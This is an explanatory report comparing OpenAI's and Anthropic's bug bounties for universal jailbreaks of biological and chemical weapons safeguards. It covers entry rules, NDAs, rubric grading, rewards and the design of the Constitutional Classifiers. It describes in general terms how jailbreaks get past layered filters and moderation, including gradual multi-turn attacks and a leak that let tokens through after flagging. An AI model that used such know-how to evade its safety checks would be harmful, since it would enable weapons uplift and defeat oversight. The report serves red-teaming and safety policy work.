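# OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks: a comparison

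## What are these bounties, and why do they look for universal jailbreaks?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the ChatGPT and Claude AI models, pay outside researchers to break the safeguards meant to stop those models from helping anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. The programs are modeled on bug bounties, which are standing offers to reward people who find a flaw in a product and report it privately. In these programs, the flaw is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a guarded model to answer all, or nearly all, of a set of forbidden questions, most of them about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic announced its first bounty of this kind in August 2024. OpenAI followed in July 2025, and both companies ran further rounds in 2026.

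### Paying for a jailbreak and paying for a software flaw

Bug bounties are common in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, they help a company find bugs it may otherwise have missed and give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. OpenAI's ordinary programme, a typical example, opened with rewards from $200 to $20,000, depending on the severity of the flaw (OpenAI, 2023). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the much higher maximum now offered for exceptional critical findings.

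A finding in such a programme is usually a discrete fault, such as an exposed access key, which an engineer can find and fix, then check that it has gone. OpenAI kept its models' answers out of the programme because, as it explained on the programme's web page, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often call for substantial research (quoted in TechTarget). It made a similar exclusion three years later, when it opened a public bounty for safety problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI left jailbreaks out of scope and pointed to the private campaigns it runs from time to time on particular harms, including biological risk.

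The idea of rewarding people for finding safety problems in AI models predates both companies' biology bounties. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a research report from the first half of 2023, proposed such programmes by analogy with cybersecurity. The analogy is imperfect, partly because a jailbreak exploits how a trained model behaves, and there may be no faulty line of code behind it. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that there was broad recognition that all deployed models were jailbreakable to some extent. A company would therefore learn little from a bounty that paid for any jailbreak.

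Jailbreaks also succeed to different degrees. A model may respond to a forbidden question with a vague outline, a partly correct answer, or everything it would have written without safeguards. In a 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs, and that the field has no agreed framework for describing their severity. An organiser paying for jailbreaks has to decide beforehand how much counts as success, so both companies give entrants a fixed list of target questions.

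A company can retrain its safeguards on a reported attack and still leave them open to variations of it. After further testing, Anthropic found its first filters vulnerable to two broad categories of attack and redesigned them, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. By contrast, one flaw found during the first bounty was an ordinary bug, with a specific location in the system and a definite fix. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on that round, describes a report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak but had exploited an implementation error. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) after a filter had already flagged the answer as harmful.

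### Why the target is a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. In its August 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that lets a user consistently bypass the safeguards across a wide range of topics. Anthropic tested for this by requiring the jailbreak to get the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

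Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Anyone with such a method effectively has an unguarded model. OpenAI's definition is narrower in one respect, since its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that would get every target question answered from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. A strategy that an attacker rewrites for each question could satisfy Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

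The case for concentrating on universal attacks starts from a particular kind of attacker, a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Sharma and colleagues ask what a model would have to do to lift that person to something like an expert's ability, an effect that the field calls uplift. They set three conditions:

- The person must be able to obtain accurate information reliably, because non-experts typically cannot check scientific claims for themselves.
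- The model must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions on which the person needs guidance.
- The answers must be highly detailed, correct and specific, going well beyond general knowledge.

A jailbreak that works on one question does not fully meet any of these conditions. Suppose a novice gets a model to explain one step of a long laboratory process. The novice cannot tell whether the explanation is right, and needs a fresh jailbreak for each later step. A universal jailbreak removes all of these obstacles. If the conditions are correct, we would learn less about the danger from a hundred reports of isolated bad answers than from one report of a method that works throughout the domain. Anthropic accordingly accepted only repeatable flaws that could draw out a variety of bad outputs. Axios gave the example of a model revealing credit card details once, in a way nobody can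 repeat, which would not have qualified.

The demand for detail also accounts for the fact that some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Anthropic measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics, where its model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under certain attacks. An attack can therefore get through the filters and still give a novice poor instructions. But the loss varied between attacks, which Anthropic took as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

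The three conditions concern novices, and Sharma and colleagues present them as their own belief, informed by published threat models. A trained biologist can check an answer and may be stuck on only two or three steps, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough. The bounties are therefore a weaker test of protection against such experts. Anthropic has acknowledged a related limit, writing in a goal it set in February 2026, now in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, that it may in future need to prevent misuse by actors more sophisticated than its bounty and similar methods can simulate.

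### What an entrant is attacking

The bounties test a model together with the safeguards around it. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules used to train them. The rules for chemistry, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample questions and answers based on the rules, software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in known jailbreaking styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the result. In the first version, one classifier read the user's input. Another read the answer as the model produced it, estimated at each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off once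 the estimate passed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compare these layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because each layer has holes but fewer holes go through all of them.

Anthropic has since changed this design. A probe that needs little compute now screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it works. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks the question and answer together. Anthropic reports that the extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

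False alarms matter here because a filter that blocks all of biology would be very hard to jailbreak but useless to biologists. Sharma and colleagues note that the prototype in the first bounty favoured robustness and refused far more than later versions did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had since cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A bounty result therefore applies to a particular set of filters at a particular time, and may not hold for later ones.

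OpenAI's models have similarly layered safeguards, and an outside test shows the layers working separately. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant without the system-level biological classifiers rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer layer had been blocking requests that the inner one let through. A bounty entrant normally has to get past both layers at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made this explicit by requiring the winning prompt to succeed without triggering moderation.

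### The link to each company's safety policy

Anthropic's bounties are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023 that calls for stronger safeguards as models' capabilities become more dangerous. The relevant safeguards are AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model. In biology and related fields, the threshold for requiring ASL-3 was CBRN-3, which Anthropic defined as the ability to significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such people are similar to the novice in the argument for universal jailbreaks.

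By October 2024, Anthropic planned to use bounty findings to update its classifiers and to detect new jailbreaks that needed a rapid response. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened a second bounty on safeguards it had developed to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. Four days after that round closed, the company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic listed the bounty alongside vetted access for trusted users and monitoring of public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

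Anthropic (2026) has since changed the policy considerably. It published a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections on its most capable models. In the February risk report, Anthropic included the bounty among its mitigations for those models, and in the October 2026 edition of the roadmap it still lists bug bounties as one of its methods for assessing the threat of jailbreaks. It adds that its tools may evolve as long as the protections stay at least as rigorous. Anthropic has therefore committed to a level of protection, and it could drop the bounty if it judged that another method would maintain that level.

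OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set a "High" level of biological and chemical capability, which a model reaches if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and required safeguards before such a model is released. OpenAI first treated a model as High when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and it invited applications for its first biology bounty the same day. OpenAI still uses the framework, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) has Preparedness sections on biological and chemical capability and the matching safeguards. However, the link between the framework and the bounty is looser than at Anthropic. In its invitations of July 2025, September 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI mentioned strengthening safeguards for advanced capabilities in biology, but not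 the framework.

### Programmes and systems tested

For the first bounty, Anthropic put prototype classifiers around the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the public demo, an open challenge held from 3 to 10 February 2025, used the same model family. OpenAI generally named one product at a time, as in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), until it turned that round into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

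| Date | Company | Programme | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (announced) | Anthropic | First universal jailbreak bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Anthropic | Public demo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Constitutional Classifiers |
| May 2025, to 18 May | Anthropic | Second bounty | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated classifiers |
| From 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Follow-on bounty | Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers |
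| July 2025 | OpenAI | Agent bio bug bounty | ChatGPT agent |
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 bio bug bounty | GPT-5 |
| 20 April–11 September 2026 | Anthropic | Bounties on biological weapons classifiers | Three generations of production classifiers |
| 23 April–27 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop application |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | GPT-5.6 onward |

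Anthropic's bounties of August 2024 and early May 2025 tested safeguards it had not yet deployed, so if someone found a serious flaw, the company could change the safeguards before the public relied on them. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack them. By 2026 Anthropic was also testing classifiers already in production.

It is less clear whether the bounties cover the newest models. OpenAI said its continuing programme was open to its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, but that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July 2026 and that it would tell participating researchers about later changes. Those researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, so the scope could widen without public notice. The July invitation does not mention a GPT-6 model. Anthropic has identified the generations of classifiers in its 2026 rounds but not the Claude models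 behind them, and its separate programme for Claude Fable 5 takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic's roadmap lists bug bounties among the protections for its most powerful models, which suggests that the policy covers newer Claude models, but it gives no dates for a biology round after 11 September.

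## Who may take part, and what may they reveal?

Both companies have restricted entry to every round except Anthropic's public demo of February 2025, which was open to anyone and lasted a week. Anthropic's other rounds have been by invitation, and OpenAI has chosen the entrants for all of its own.

### How the companies choose entrants

Anthropic described its selection in most detail for the first bounty. Applicants had eight days in August 2024 to fill in a form about their jailbreaking experience and answer open-ended questions. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest scorers. Sharma and colleagues report 800 applications and 405 invitations, six of them to people recruited by other routes. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full time, but the group also included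 professors and motivated newcomers.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people, fewer than half of those invited, were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Someone could meet that standard in a single sitting. The number of invitations is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a bounty produces.

When Anthropic announced this round, it said it would start with invited researchers and open the initiative more broadly later. The demo opened it more broadly for a week. In May 2025 Anthropic went back to invitations, starting with researchers from the first round and adding applicants who had red-teaming experience. The follow-on bounty on Claude Opus 4 kept the same rule. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's 2026 programme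 accepts people only by application or invitation, and only if they can show relevant experience.

OpenAI's selection method has changed less. In its first three rounds, it invited people from what it called a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and considered applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. In 2025, applicants gave their name, affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026, OpenAI was asking only for name, affiliation and experience. Applicants have always needed an existing ChatGPT account.

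OpenAI has lengthened the application period from 12 days for ChatGPT agent to three weeks for GPT-5 and two months for GPT-5.5, and its continuing programme has no closing date. In the GPT-5.5 round it began admitting people in cohorts, so an applicant who missed the first could still join a later one. Nobody who applied to that round has to reapply for the continuing programme. These changes help researchers who hear about the bounty late. OpenAI's invitations include no figures for applications or acceptances, so they do not show how hard it is to get in.

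### What entrants are given

Anthropic gave its 2024 entrants access to safeguards it had not yet deployed and described the system's architecture to them. They sent their attacks through Anthropic's API or its Workbench console. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a conservative test, since a real attacker would get less feedback and would typically lack the expertise to judge an answer. Entrants to the bounty that opened in early May 2025 also received early access, instructions and feedback.

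Entrants in OpenAI's bounties have attacked products already on the market. In the GPT-5.5 round, for example, only attacks on the model inside the Codex desktop application counted. OpenAI gives accepted applicants access to a bounty platform, but its invitations do not offer a description of the safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 test was more demanding because entrants knew how the filters fit together and could look for the gaps between them. A successful attack on a deployed product, however, shows that the public version is vulnerable. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the company could hardly have released it in that form.

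A leak could also do more harm if the system was already released. Anthropic would have had time to respond to a leaked attack on its unreleased filters, whereas a published attack on ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 might have worked the same day. Anthropic no longer had that extra time after 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 and began a bounty on the classifiers protecting it. By the time OpenAI opened its first round that July, the two companies had a similar reason to ask for confidentiality.

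### What entrants must keep secret

The companies' published terms differ more on secrecy than on entry.

| Programme | Who could enter | Disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Invited applicants | No NDA in the announcement |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | Request to follow the disclosure policy |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (two rounds) | Earlier entrants and invited applicants | No NDA in the announcement |
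| Anthropic, 2026 | Experienced researchers, by invitation or application | NDA, according to the forum post |
| OpenAI, July 2025 to April 2026 (three rounds) | Vetted list and accepted applicants | NDA on prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | NDA, with no scope given in the invitation |

OpenAI introduced very broad confidentiality wording in July 2025 and repeated it in its next two rounds. "Completions" are the model's answers, so an entrant may not publish the attack or what it produced. "Communications" presumably includes the messages in which OpenAI accepts or rejects a claim. None of the invitations gives an end date for the duty of confidentiality.

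Anthropic's rules for its private rounds are harder to establish. Its announcements of August 2024 and May 2025 cover applications, rewards and feedback but do not mention an NDA, though the company could have presented one after accepting applicants. According to the forum post, the 2026 programme requires an NDA, as OpenAI's does, but the post does not describe its terms. Anthropic's private entrants therefore probably sign one now. It is unclear whether it is as broad as OpenAI's, or whether earlier entrants signed anything similar.

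The demo had looser terms. Anthropic asked participants to follow its general disclosure policy, and put the full conditions for the prize money on HackerOne. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) tells researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else until they have written notice from the company. It also supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, as is usual for software flaws. The version cited here is dated four days after the demo closed. It excludes red-teaming of Anthropic's models from the flaws it covers, so it fits a jailbreak contest awkwardly. Anthropic published the general types of strategy that had worked, and Sharma and colleagues later added the winners' names to their post about the demo.

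The two companies also differ on whether participants may tell other AI companies what they find. Anthropic's policy encourages anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them. In the May 2026 terms of its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports, but those terms don't cover jailbreaks. An OpenAI entrant whose prompt also worked on Claude would apparently need OpenAI's permission before warning Anthropic, because the NDA covers both the prompt and the finding. If attacks carry over from one company's model to another's, the need for permission could leave the second company exposed for longer than necessary.

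### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

People outside the private programmes can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic. In 2024 it asked them to email its user safety team. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats and were found on a public platform or forum, such as social media. On its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, which holds the form, Anthropic more broadly invites reports of any jailbreak of this kind that the sender has "identified", so people can presumably also report ones they discovered themselves.

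The page does not mention a reward. According to the forum post, the form included a specific question that the jailbreak had to get the model to answer, and Anthropic promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days. The form was still listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection in May 2026. It complements the company's paid monitoring of forums and black markets, since it can bring in attacks already in circulation that no bounty entrant has reported. But it gives skilled outsiders little reason to spend weeks looking for new attacks.

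OpenAI's public safety bounty is less useful for this purpose because it leaves jailbreaks to the private campaigns. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, but a universal jailbreak would rarely meet both conditions.

### The dispute over openness

Vetting and secrecy are easier to justify here than in most bug bounties, because a successful entrant gets detailed answers about weapons and a method for getting more. The companies can make those answers less dangerous through their choice of questions. Anthropic described its 2024 target questions as non-infohazardous, meaning that the questions themselves were safe to share, and it blacked out parts of the sample answers it published. It cannot control what entrants do with their access in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 paper on its newer filters,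 excluded queries from users who might have been using the bounty for something other than red teaming. Some of those users may only have wanted access to a model, but the need to exclude their queries supports some screening of entrants.

A universal jailbreak is also reusable. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw waits for the repair and then publishes, but variations of a jailbreak can still work after the repair, so there may never be a safe time to publish. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects this concern. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The same reasoning applies to biology, and it is the best argument for an NDA rather than coordinated disclosure. However, it justifies keeping only the attack secret. A company could reveal how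 many claims it had received, and its broad reasons for refusing them, without helping an attacker.

Anthropic's stated reason for invitations is more practical. It wanted to answer submissions promptly, and HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives the same reason. The first bounty brought in 113 reports, of which reviewers set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong domain. An open programme would presumably attract many more poor reports. But HackerOne's reviewers were already using Claude to grade submissions, and the demo also relied on an automated grader. Anthropic checked the demo's records and found that only 0.26% of graded submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. People still had to decide which of the finalists' methods were universal, but that is much less work than reading every attempt,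 so review time is a weak reason for keeping a programme closed.

The main drawback of vetting is that it excludes people who might have succeeded. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their entrants represented only a subset of potential adversaries. A talented jailbreaker with no affiliation or track record could do badly on either company's form, and a malicious one would not apply. Participants in the open demo found a universal jailbreak, which no one had done in the vetted bounty. We cannot attribute this to openness alone, because the demo also used different classifiers, focused on chemical weapons and had eight questions instead of ten.

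Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from checking its decision to reject a claim. In a 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined examples that a researcher had shared and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. An OpenAI bounty entrant whose claim was rejected could not even show others the prompt, the answer or the company's reply.

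The author of the forum post makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's public safety bounty, which had rewarded six reports and listed a recent average payout of $250, its minimum. The author thinks that robust systems are the likeliest explanation, but notes that outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts or rejects. The post proposes several changes that would also affect the biology bounties:

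- a lower bar for entry, or a clear path for people who have no record to show;
- a test environment without sensitive information, where newcomers could demonstrate their skill without signing an NDA;
- public submissions wherever possible, with a language model doing the grading;
- real examples of accepted and rejected reports, in as much detail as is safe.

Neither company appears to have answered the post, but some replies are easy to predict. A test environment could use filters trained to block a harmless topic, since Anthropic says its classifiers can be adapted to any subject. But a method for beating those filters might also beat the ones that protect against weapons, and a newcomer without an NDA would be free to publish it. Detailed examples of rejected reports could also show attackers which approaches had nearly worked. The case against lowering the entry requirements is weaker,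 because Anthropic admitted newcomers in 2024 and opened a round to everyone a few months later.

Publishing how many submissions were excluded and why, as Anthropic did for its first bounty, would carry much less risk. That would not resolve refused claims, but an outside reviewer who had signed the same NDA could examine them without making the attack public. There is some precedent for such access, since Anthropic let the UK AI Safety Institute and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, red-team other prototypes of its classifiers. A reviewer would also need an agreed standard, which the field still lacks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working on a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The published draft covers cybersecurity, so a reviewer of biology claims would still have to rely on each company's own definition of success.

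## What must an entrant achieve, and what does it pay?

Anthropic has published how it grades answers to the target questions, and it has offered money for partial success in some of its private rounds. OpenAI has stricter rules on how the jailbreak must work and promises fixed sums only to entrants who get answers to every question, but it has not published what counts as an answer.

### The target questions

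Anthropic set ten CBRN questions in its 2024 bounty, eight questions about chemical weapons in the public demo, and eight CBRN questions in the later bounties reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During those later bounties it replaced four of the eight questions and gave entrants the previous ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. OpenAI set ten questions on biology and chemistry for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, then five "bio safety" questions for GPT-5.5. In July 2026 OpenAI referred only to a "predefined biosafety challenge" and did not say how many questions it had.

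OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty offered the same $25,000 for clearing five questions instead of ten, but a shorter list isn't necessarily easier, because questions vary greatly in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions whose answers a malicious actor would need in practice. Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's question lists, they cannot tell whether its 2026 challenge was easier than the earlier one.

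### OpenAI's rules on the prompt

OpenAI requires entrants to use one prompt in a clean chat, which excludes attacks that depend on a long exchange, such as those that approach a forbidden subject gradually. Anthropic let entrants in its 2024 bounty use any technique, and they used gradual approaches among many others.

A prompt that works from a clean chat is easy to share and especially dangerous in the hands of a novice, who could paste it in without knowing how it works. OpenAI's main prize does not cover methods that take an hour of conversation, though a patient attacker could still use one. The prize's wording also leaves unclear whether entrants must start a new chat for each question or may ask them all in the same one.

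In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI added the condition that the prompt must succeed "without prompting moderation". Under its July 2025 terms, a prompt that triggered a filter but still produced all ten answers could have qualified. The new condition makes the test more realistic, since an attacker who triggers moderation may lose the account before getting what they need. Sharma and colleagues note in their post about the demo that a company could monitor users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and update its defences. Anthropic's entrants, however, lost only time when an attempt was blocked.

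OpenAI does not define "moderation" in its invitations. The term could mean a visible refusal or a flag for later review that the entrant could not see. The condition presumably applies only to the winning run, because hardly anyone could compete if it also applied to the failed attempts before it.

Anthropic allows more adaptation between questions than OpenAI does, within limits. One demo participant got all eight answers but had to give the model parts of the last answer and substantially change the attack for some of the others. Sharma and colleagues called this jailbreak borderline, but it would have failed under OpenAI's rules.

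### How Anthropic grades an answer

Anthropic's private bounties use rubric grading, which compares an entrant's answer with what an unguarded model (one without safeguards) would have written. Take a harmless question, "How do I bake a sourdough loaf?", with invented numbers:

1. Anthropic puts the question to an unguarded model and collects five separate answers.
2. A language model lists the key points in each answer, typically 8 to 18 of them, and combines the lists into one rubric. Suppose the sourdough rubric has 12 points, including the ratio of flour to water, the length of the first rise and the oven temperature.
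3. Anthropic calculates how many of these points an unguarded answer covers on average. The usual figure is about two-thirds, which here means 8 of the 12.
4. A language model counts the points in the entrant's answer. The pass mark is half the unguarded average, rounded up if necessary, so an answer with 4 points passes.

An entrant could therefore pass by giving the flour ratio, the rising time, the oven temperature and the baking time, without mentioning salt or how to make a starter. In this example, half the unguarded score is only a third of the rubric. That low bar suits a safety test, because overlooking a dangerous answer is worse than paying for a mediocre one.

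Anthropic took some precautions against undeserved points. It told the model that writes the rubric to leave out general knowledge and any words already in the question. Entrants who disguised the model's answers had to supply decoded versions, and all entrants had to send message identifiers so that Anthropic could confirm where the answers came from. In Anthropic's automated tests, a language model also judged, as a final step, whether the text answered the question. Anthropic did not use this step in the 2024 bounty, where the number of matching points decided the result.

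The rubric measures similarity to the unguarded model, not accuracy. If the unguarded model consistently gave the wrong oven temperature, an entrant would earn a point for repeating the mistake and none for correcting it.

For the demo, Anthropic used a simpler method. Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and judged whether they shared enough details. Anthropic did not publish a numerical pass mark for this comparison.

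In the later bounties, Anthropic kept the half-score pass and added a "strong pass" for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, which would be 6 points for the sourdough question. It also defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions. This measure is for comparing defences, and an attack can meet it without being universal.

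### What OpenAI leaves unsaid

OpenAI does not say in any of its four invitations how detailed an answer must be, who grades it, or how often a prompt must work. The GPT-5.5 listing says only that the prompt must "successfully answer" five questions. In its public safety bounty, however, OpenAI requires certain attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least 50% of the time.

Anthropic published its general method and pass mark without publishing the rubrics for its live questions. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so a researcher deciding whether to spend several weeks on its challenge cannot judge beforehand whether a vague or incomplete answer would count. OpenAI may give accepted entrants a fuller standard under their non-disclosure agreements, and it has a reason to keep the details private, since a published rubric for a weapons question would list the main points of the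 answer.

### The rewards on offer

The table gives the rewards that each company advertised or later described, not the amounts it paid out.

| Programme | Target questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | 10, CBRN | Up to $15,000 per report | Scaled by number of questions answered |
| Anthropic, February 2025 (demo) | 8, chemical weapons | $20,000 to the first finder | $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions |
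| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN, number not announced | Up to $25,000 | None announced |
| Anthropic, later bounties | 8, CBRN | Up to $35,000 | Scaled by questions answered, with a 1.05 multiplier for each extra strong pass |
| OpenAI, July 2025 and August–September 2025 | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 to the first finder | $10,000 to the first team using several prompts; discretionary awards for partial wins |
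| OpenAI, April 2026 | 5, biosafety | $25,000 to the first finder | Discretionary awards for partial wins |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Number not announced | $50,000 | Discretionary awards for partial wins |

Anthropic opened the demo without prize money and added the two first-finder prizes two days later, on 5 February 2025. According to HackerOne, the $10,000 prize was for a participant who used different jailbreaks on different questions.

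OpenAI currently offers $50,000. The offer at first covered GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. The higher maximum that Pogorelec reported is for OpenAI's general bug bounty.

Anthropic's current reward is less certain. The $35,000 maximum comes from a paper published in January 2026 and appears to be the latest public figure. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its software bounty does not state what it pays for jailbreaks. An invited researcher may know of a newer figure.

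### Three imaginary entries

For most entrants, the rules for entries that fall short of a first, complete success matter more than the headline amounts. The figures below cover three such entries: one method that gets most of the questions answered, several methods that together get all of them answered, and a universal jailbreak submitted after someone else has already found one. Anthropic did not publish the exact scale it used in 2024, so the figures assume that it paid in proportion to the number of questions answered.

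| Entry | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, later bounties | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method answers 80% of the questions (6 of 8 in Anthropic's later bounties) | $12,000 | A reduced share of the maximum | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Several methods together answer all the questions | $15,000 in total, if they do not overlap | Reduced shares, one for each report | $10,000 to the first team | Discretionary |
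| A second universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000, if novel | Up to $35,000 | No listed prize | Apparently $50,000 |

An entrant in Anthropic's 2024 bounty had little reason to hold back a method that worked on most questions but not all, since it could earn a partial payment and the rules allowed a retry. An OpenAI entrant who has cleared four of five questions has more reason to wait. An early report might earn a small discretionary award or nothing, and OpenAI might then block the method before the entrant can finish. It is safer for the entrant to keep working in private, so OpenAI learns of the weakness later. In the demo, an incomplete method would have won nothing under the advertised rules, since both prizes required all eight answers.

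Paying in proportion to the number of questions answered can reward several narrow attacks more than one universal attack. On such a scale, three methods that each answered five of the ten questions would have earned $22,500 in separate reports, while one method that answered all ten would have earned $15,000. Anthropic may not have used this scale, but it later raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions, explicitly to encourage universality. OpenAI at first promised $10,000 to the first team that answered all the questions with several prompts. It dropped this prize from the GPT-5.5 round, so such a team would now be paid only at OpenAI's discretion.

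Anthropic did not limit its rewards to the first universal jailbreak in either its 2024 or its May 2025 offer. The 2024 offer was for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks", so a second finder with a different method would seem to qualify, but someone who reported the same method again probably would not. The May 2025 offer was up to $25,000 for "verified universal jailbreaks". Anthropic's software bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw, but that rule does not cover jailbreaks.

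OpenAI limited its main prize to the first finder until July 2026, when it announced a reward for "a universal jailbreak" without saying it had to be the first. The omission may be deliberate or just looser drafting, but it could matter more than the increase in the prize from $25,000 to $50,000. Under the 2025 terms, someone with a one-in-five chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and an even chance of being first if they found one, could expect an average of $2,500 from the main prize. If OpenAI now pays every finder, that average rises fourfold to $10,000, although the prize has only doubled.

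A first-finder prize encourages people to report quickly, but it gives everyone else a reason to stop once they suspect somebody has won. A second jailbreak can be just as valuable to the company if it exploits a different weakness. Paying for each new method therefore suits a continuing programme better, provided the company can recognise minor variations of the same attack.

Anthropic later added a multiplier that rewards more detailed answers, while OpenAI advertises no bonus for detail. In 2024 Anthropic paid entrants nothing extra for going beyond half the unguarded score, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. The multiplier addresses this, and eight strong passes would add 40% to a reward if Anthropic adds the bonuses together, or about 48% if it compounds them. Anthropic has not said which it does, or whether the bonus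 can take a reward above $35,000.

### The dispute over partial jailbreaks

On the day Anthropic opened the demo, Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, wrote that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

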